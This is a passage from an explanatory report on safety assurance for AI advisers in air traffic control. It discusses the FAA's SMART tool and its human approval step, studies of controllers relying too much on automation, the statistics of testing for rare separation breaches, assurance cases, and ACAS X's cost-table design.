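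Changes to air traffic control itself follow another route because the FAA both regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic service. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026) sets out the service's own safety process, including safety performance targets, a plan for monitoring the change, and who has the authority to accept the remaining risk. It also covers changes that prove riskier in operation than predicted, which matters for a learned adviser because a prediction based on simulated traffic may well be wrong.

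### Human approval as a safeguard

The FAA's SMART tool relies heavily on human approval. It combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion and suggest changes to routes and schedules. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington analyse its output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the FAA as saying that local managers can "accept or pass on" each suggestion.

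Phillip Buckendorf, who runs the company that built SMART, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision". But EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person also needs training, a clear responsibility, suitable alerts and a workable way to override the system and recover. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

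The role seems fairly realistic for SMART, which plans hours, days or weeks ahead, so reviewers usually have time to think. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that the tool is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety. If a manager approves a poor route, controllers still separate the aircraft that fly it. An adviser that proposes turns within minutes of a conflict has far fewer safeguards, because only the warning systems and the pilots remain after the controller.

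The published evidence for SMART concerns its benefits. The FAA extended the tool from the Washington area to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November. By then it had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Even if none of those reroutes caused a problem, 180 cases are too few to rule out a problem rate of one in 60.

More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA in October to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If it began with the launch on 21 September, the national expansion came on day 50. AVweb reports that the FAA did not address the questions about testing and training in its announcement. The controllers' union had no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators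 turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

None of this shows that SMART is unsafe. Some suspected the new tool when a ground stop halted flights across the country for more than four hours on 13 November, but the FAA ruled it out and blamed ageing equipment (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). But the public record contains little evidence about how well reviewers catch a bad suggestion.

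Experiments outside air traffic control give reason to measure this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. The students knew that the other instruments were fully reliable, but those with the aid still followed its recommendations about 65% of the time when the instruments contradicted them. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without it.

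Professionals can also rely too much on automation. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts in simulated traffic. When the aid worked, it improved their performance and lowered their workload. But when it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice that conflict than when they worked without the aid. The study tested missed warnings rather than bad turn advice, and the students reading gauges in the other experiment are a poor guide to how controllers treat an advisory. Still, in both experiments people relied too much on a tool that was nearly always right, as a well-trained adviser will be.

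Suppose 2% of a model's advisories break a rule, and a controller catches 99% of those. At 1,000 advisories a day, one forbidden advisory gets through every five days. To cut that rate to one in ten million advisories, the controller would have to miss no more than one in 200,000 forbidden advisories. No experiment has shown human review to be close to that reliable. Improving the model also makes review harder in one respect, because the controller sees fewer bad advisories and has less reason to look for them.

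A developer could measure the miss rate by adding known bad advisories to a simulator session and counting how many the controllers accept. The MUFASA and MAHALO experiments offered only workable solutions, so they did not measure this. If a developer cites human review of every suggestion as a safeguard, a regulator could use the miss rate to judge how well that review works.

money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reports that EASA also plans to survey the public on whether they would accept AI that makes recommendations or decisions, and whether operators must always be able to intervene. The answers should help EASA decide what role to allow a system, but they can't establish whether it keeps aircraft 5 miles apart.

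### How far testing can go

The 30 million clean advisories mentioned earlier, which would support a breach rate below one in ten million, come from a short calculation. If each advisory independently has a probability p of breaking a rule, the chance of seeing no breach in n advisories is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

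A single breach during the test makes it much longer.

| Breaches during the test | Advisories needed to support a rate below one in ten million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 3 | 78 million |

A system with a true rate of one breach per 30 million advisories is three times better than the target, but it has only a 37% chance of passing this test by completing 30 million advisories without a breach. If engineers then fix the fault and retrain the model, they have a new system and must start counting again.

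Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it looks. At 1,000 advisories per simulated day, 100 copies of Project Bluebird's simulator, each running at 50 times normal speed, could produce 30 million advisories in six days, if the model and its checks kept up. But if simulated pilots never turn a minute late, these runs will not show whether the adviser leaves room for such delays.

Testing on real traffic avoids some of this problem. EASA's latest guidance provides for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on live data without affecting anything. A hundred sectors in shadow for a year would generate about 36 million advisories, all from one unchanged version of the model. These advisories would not be independent, because the same airlines fly the same routes at the same times, and engineers learn little more from a thousand near-copies of an encounter than from one. Aircraft in shadow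 operations also follow the human controller's instructions, so the system is never tested on the situations its own advisories would have created.

Testing is more efficient when it concentrates on difficult encounters. Suppose recorded traffic shows that one advisory in 10,000 concerns a difficult encounter, such as three aircraft converging while a restricted area is active. If the system breaks a rule in fewer than one in 1,000 of these, they contribute less than one breach per ten million advisories, and 3,000 clean simulated examples are enough to support that. The saving depends on a complete list of difficult encounters, because these tests will miss faults in situations nobody thought to list. Ordinary encounters need evidence too.

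A constraint layer allows another shortcut in testing. If the model proposes a forbidden advisory 2% of the time and the layer misses one in 200,000 of those, forbidden advisories get through at a rate of one in ten million. To support that miss rate, engineers must test the layer on 600,000 forbidden proposals without a miss. Collecting that many from the model would take about 30 million runs, but engineers can generate them deliberately and feed them straight to the layer. The proposals must resemble those the model really makes, and some tests must include wrong wind and position data, because the layer is most likely to fail then.

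### From test results to a safety argument

Regulators want to see how the pieces of evidence fit together. An assurance case shows this by stating a main safety claim, breaking it into smaller claims, and linking each to evidence and to the assumptions behind it. Developers can use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to build an assurance case for machine learning. It covers the system's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

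AMLAS-RL adapts the method to reinforcement learning and makes the process iterative. Iteration suits reinforcement learning because a policy's actions produce the situations it learns from, so the developer can't finish checking the data before training starts. The worked example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without collisions. It shows how to organise the argument, but a system managing a busy airspace sector would need far more evidence for each claim.

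Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that trains in Project Bluebird's simulator, with safe separation as one of several objectives in its reward. During a trial, the policy stays fixed and works on live traffic data, and the agent has no direct contact with pilots. These restrictions make a trial much easier to justify than operational use.

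In training, the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution. If it did the same in service, the reward penalty for losing separation would not be enough for the compliance case. The case would also need evidence of a mask or some other check on each action.

For a preference-trained adviser with a constraint layer, the argument might include these claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
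|---|---|---|
| The written rules match the regulations | Two teams' translations, compared on recorded traffic | A restricted area that both teams left out |
| The layer stops every advisory that breaks a written rule | Proofs of the algorithm and tests with forbidden proposals | Position errors larger than the margin |
| A lawful fallback is always available | Simulated encounters among three or more aircraft | Denser traffic than the developer tested |
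| Controllers can handle a handover when the system stops | Simulator sessions with sudden failures | Loss of practice after months of reliable service |
| Preference training makes the advisories more useful | Controllers' ratings of lawful advisories | Ratings from too few controllers |

Only the last claim depends mainly on preferences. If unrepresentative ratings make it false, controllers get advisories they dislike, but the separation evidence is unaffected unless controllers improvise in response. If the developer had relied on preference training to enforce the rules, the same ratings would have undermined the main safety claim.

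A well-organized argument can still be wrong, and its developer has a strong incentive to believe it. EASA asks regulators to consider what they can review themselves and what may need independent assessment. Someone outside the project should look for the entries in the right-hand column and for any that are missing from it.

### The precedent of ACAS X

The behaviour of ACAS X, an onboard collision avoidance system for aircraft, already depends partly on people's preferences. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations working for the FAA modelled how aircraft tend to move, assigned each outcome a penalty, and had a computer work out the best advice.

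The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. The expected cost of giving advice a in state s is

J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) · min J(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the aircraft will next be in state s′, and the minimum is over the advice a′ available in s′. The computer works backwards from the possible ends of an encounter and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates its current state and looks up the advice with the lowest expected cost.

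A near mid-air collision carries by far the largest penalty, but there are also smaller penalties for issuing an alert and for telling a pilot to reverse a climb into a descent. Preferences enter through these smaller penalties, which developers adjusted over many rounds in response to simulated results and to what pilots and controllers considered acceptable. Nobody trained a reward model on comparisons, but developers had to answer a similar question about how much disturbance a reduction in risk is worth.

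In an invented example, a system's penalties are 1,000 for a near mid-air collision and 1 for an alert, and an alert removes 90% of the collision risk, p. Alerting is worthwhile when 900p is greater than 1, or when p is above 0.11%. If pilots complain about unnecessary alerts and the developers raise the alert penalty to 5, the threshold becomes 0.56%, and the system would no longer alert in an encounter with a risk of 0.5%. The pilots' preferences have changed a safety decision, though not necessarily for the worse, because pilots who get too many needless alerts may start to ignore the real ones.

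The developers tested the new settings for safety rather than treating approval as evidence of it. They ran each version through very large numbers of simulated encounters based on recorded radar data and calculated the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. This would reveal a setting that pilots liked but that raised the risk ratio too far. The developers also tested prototypes in flight.

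Because the table is fixed, other researchers could check it too. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used computer-checked proofs to work out when a given piece of advice is safe, assuming the pilot responds as expected and the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed. They compared the results with a development version of the table and found states in which its advice conflicted with the proven conditions.

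A language model that reads a description of the traffic and writes an instruction has no comparable table, and it has too many possible inputs to list. Its developer would have to apply this kind of proof to the constraint layer, where the 5-mile rule is written as a formula, and keep that layer unchanged while retraining the model on preferences.
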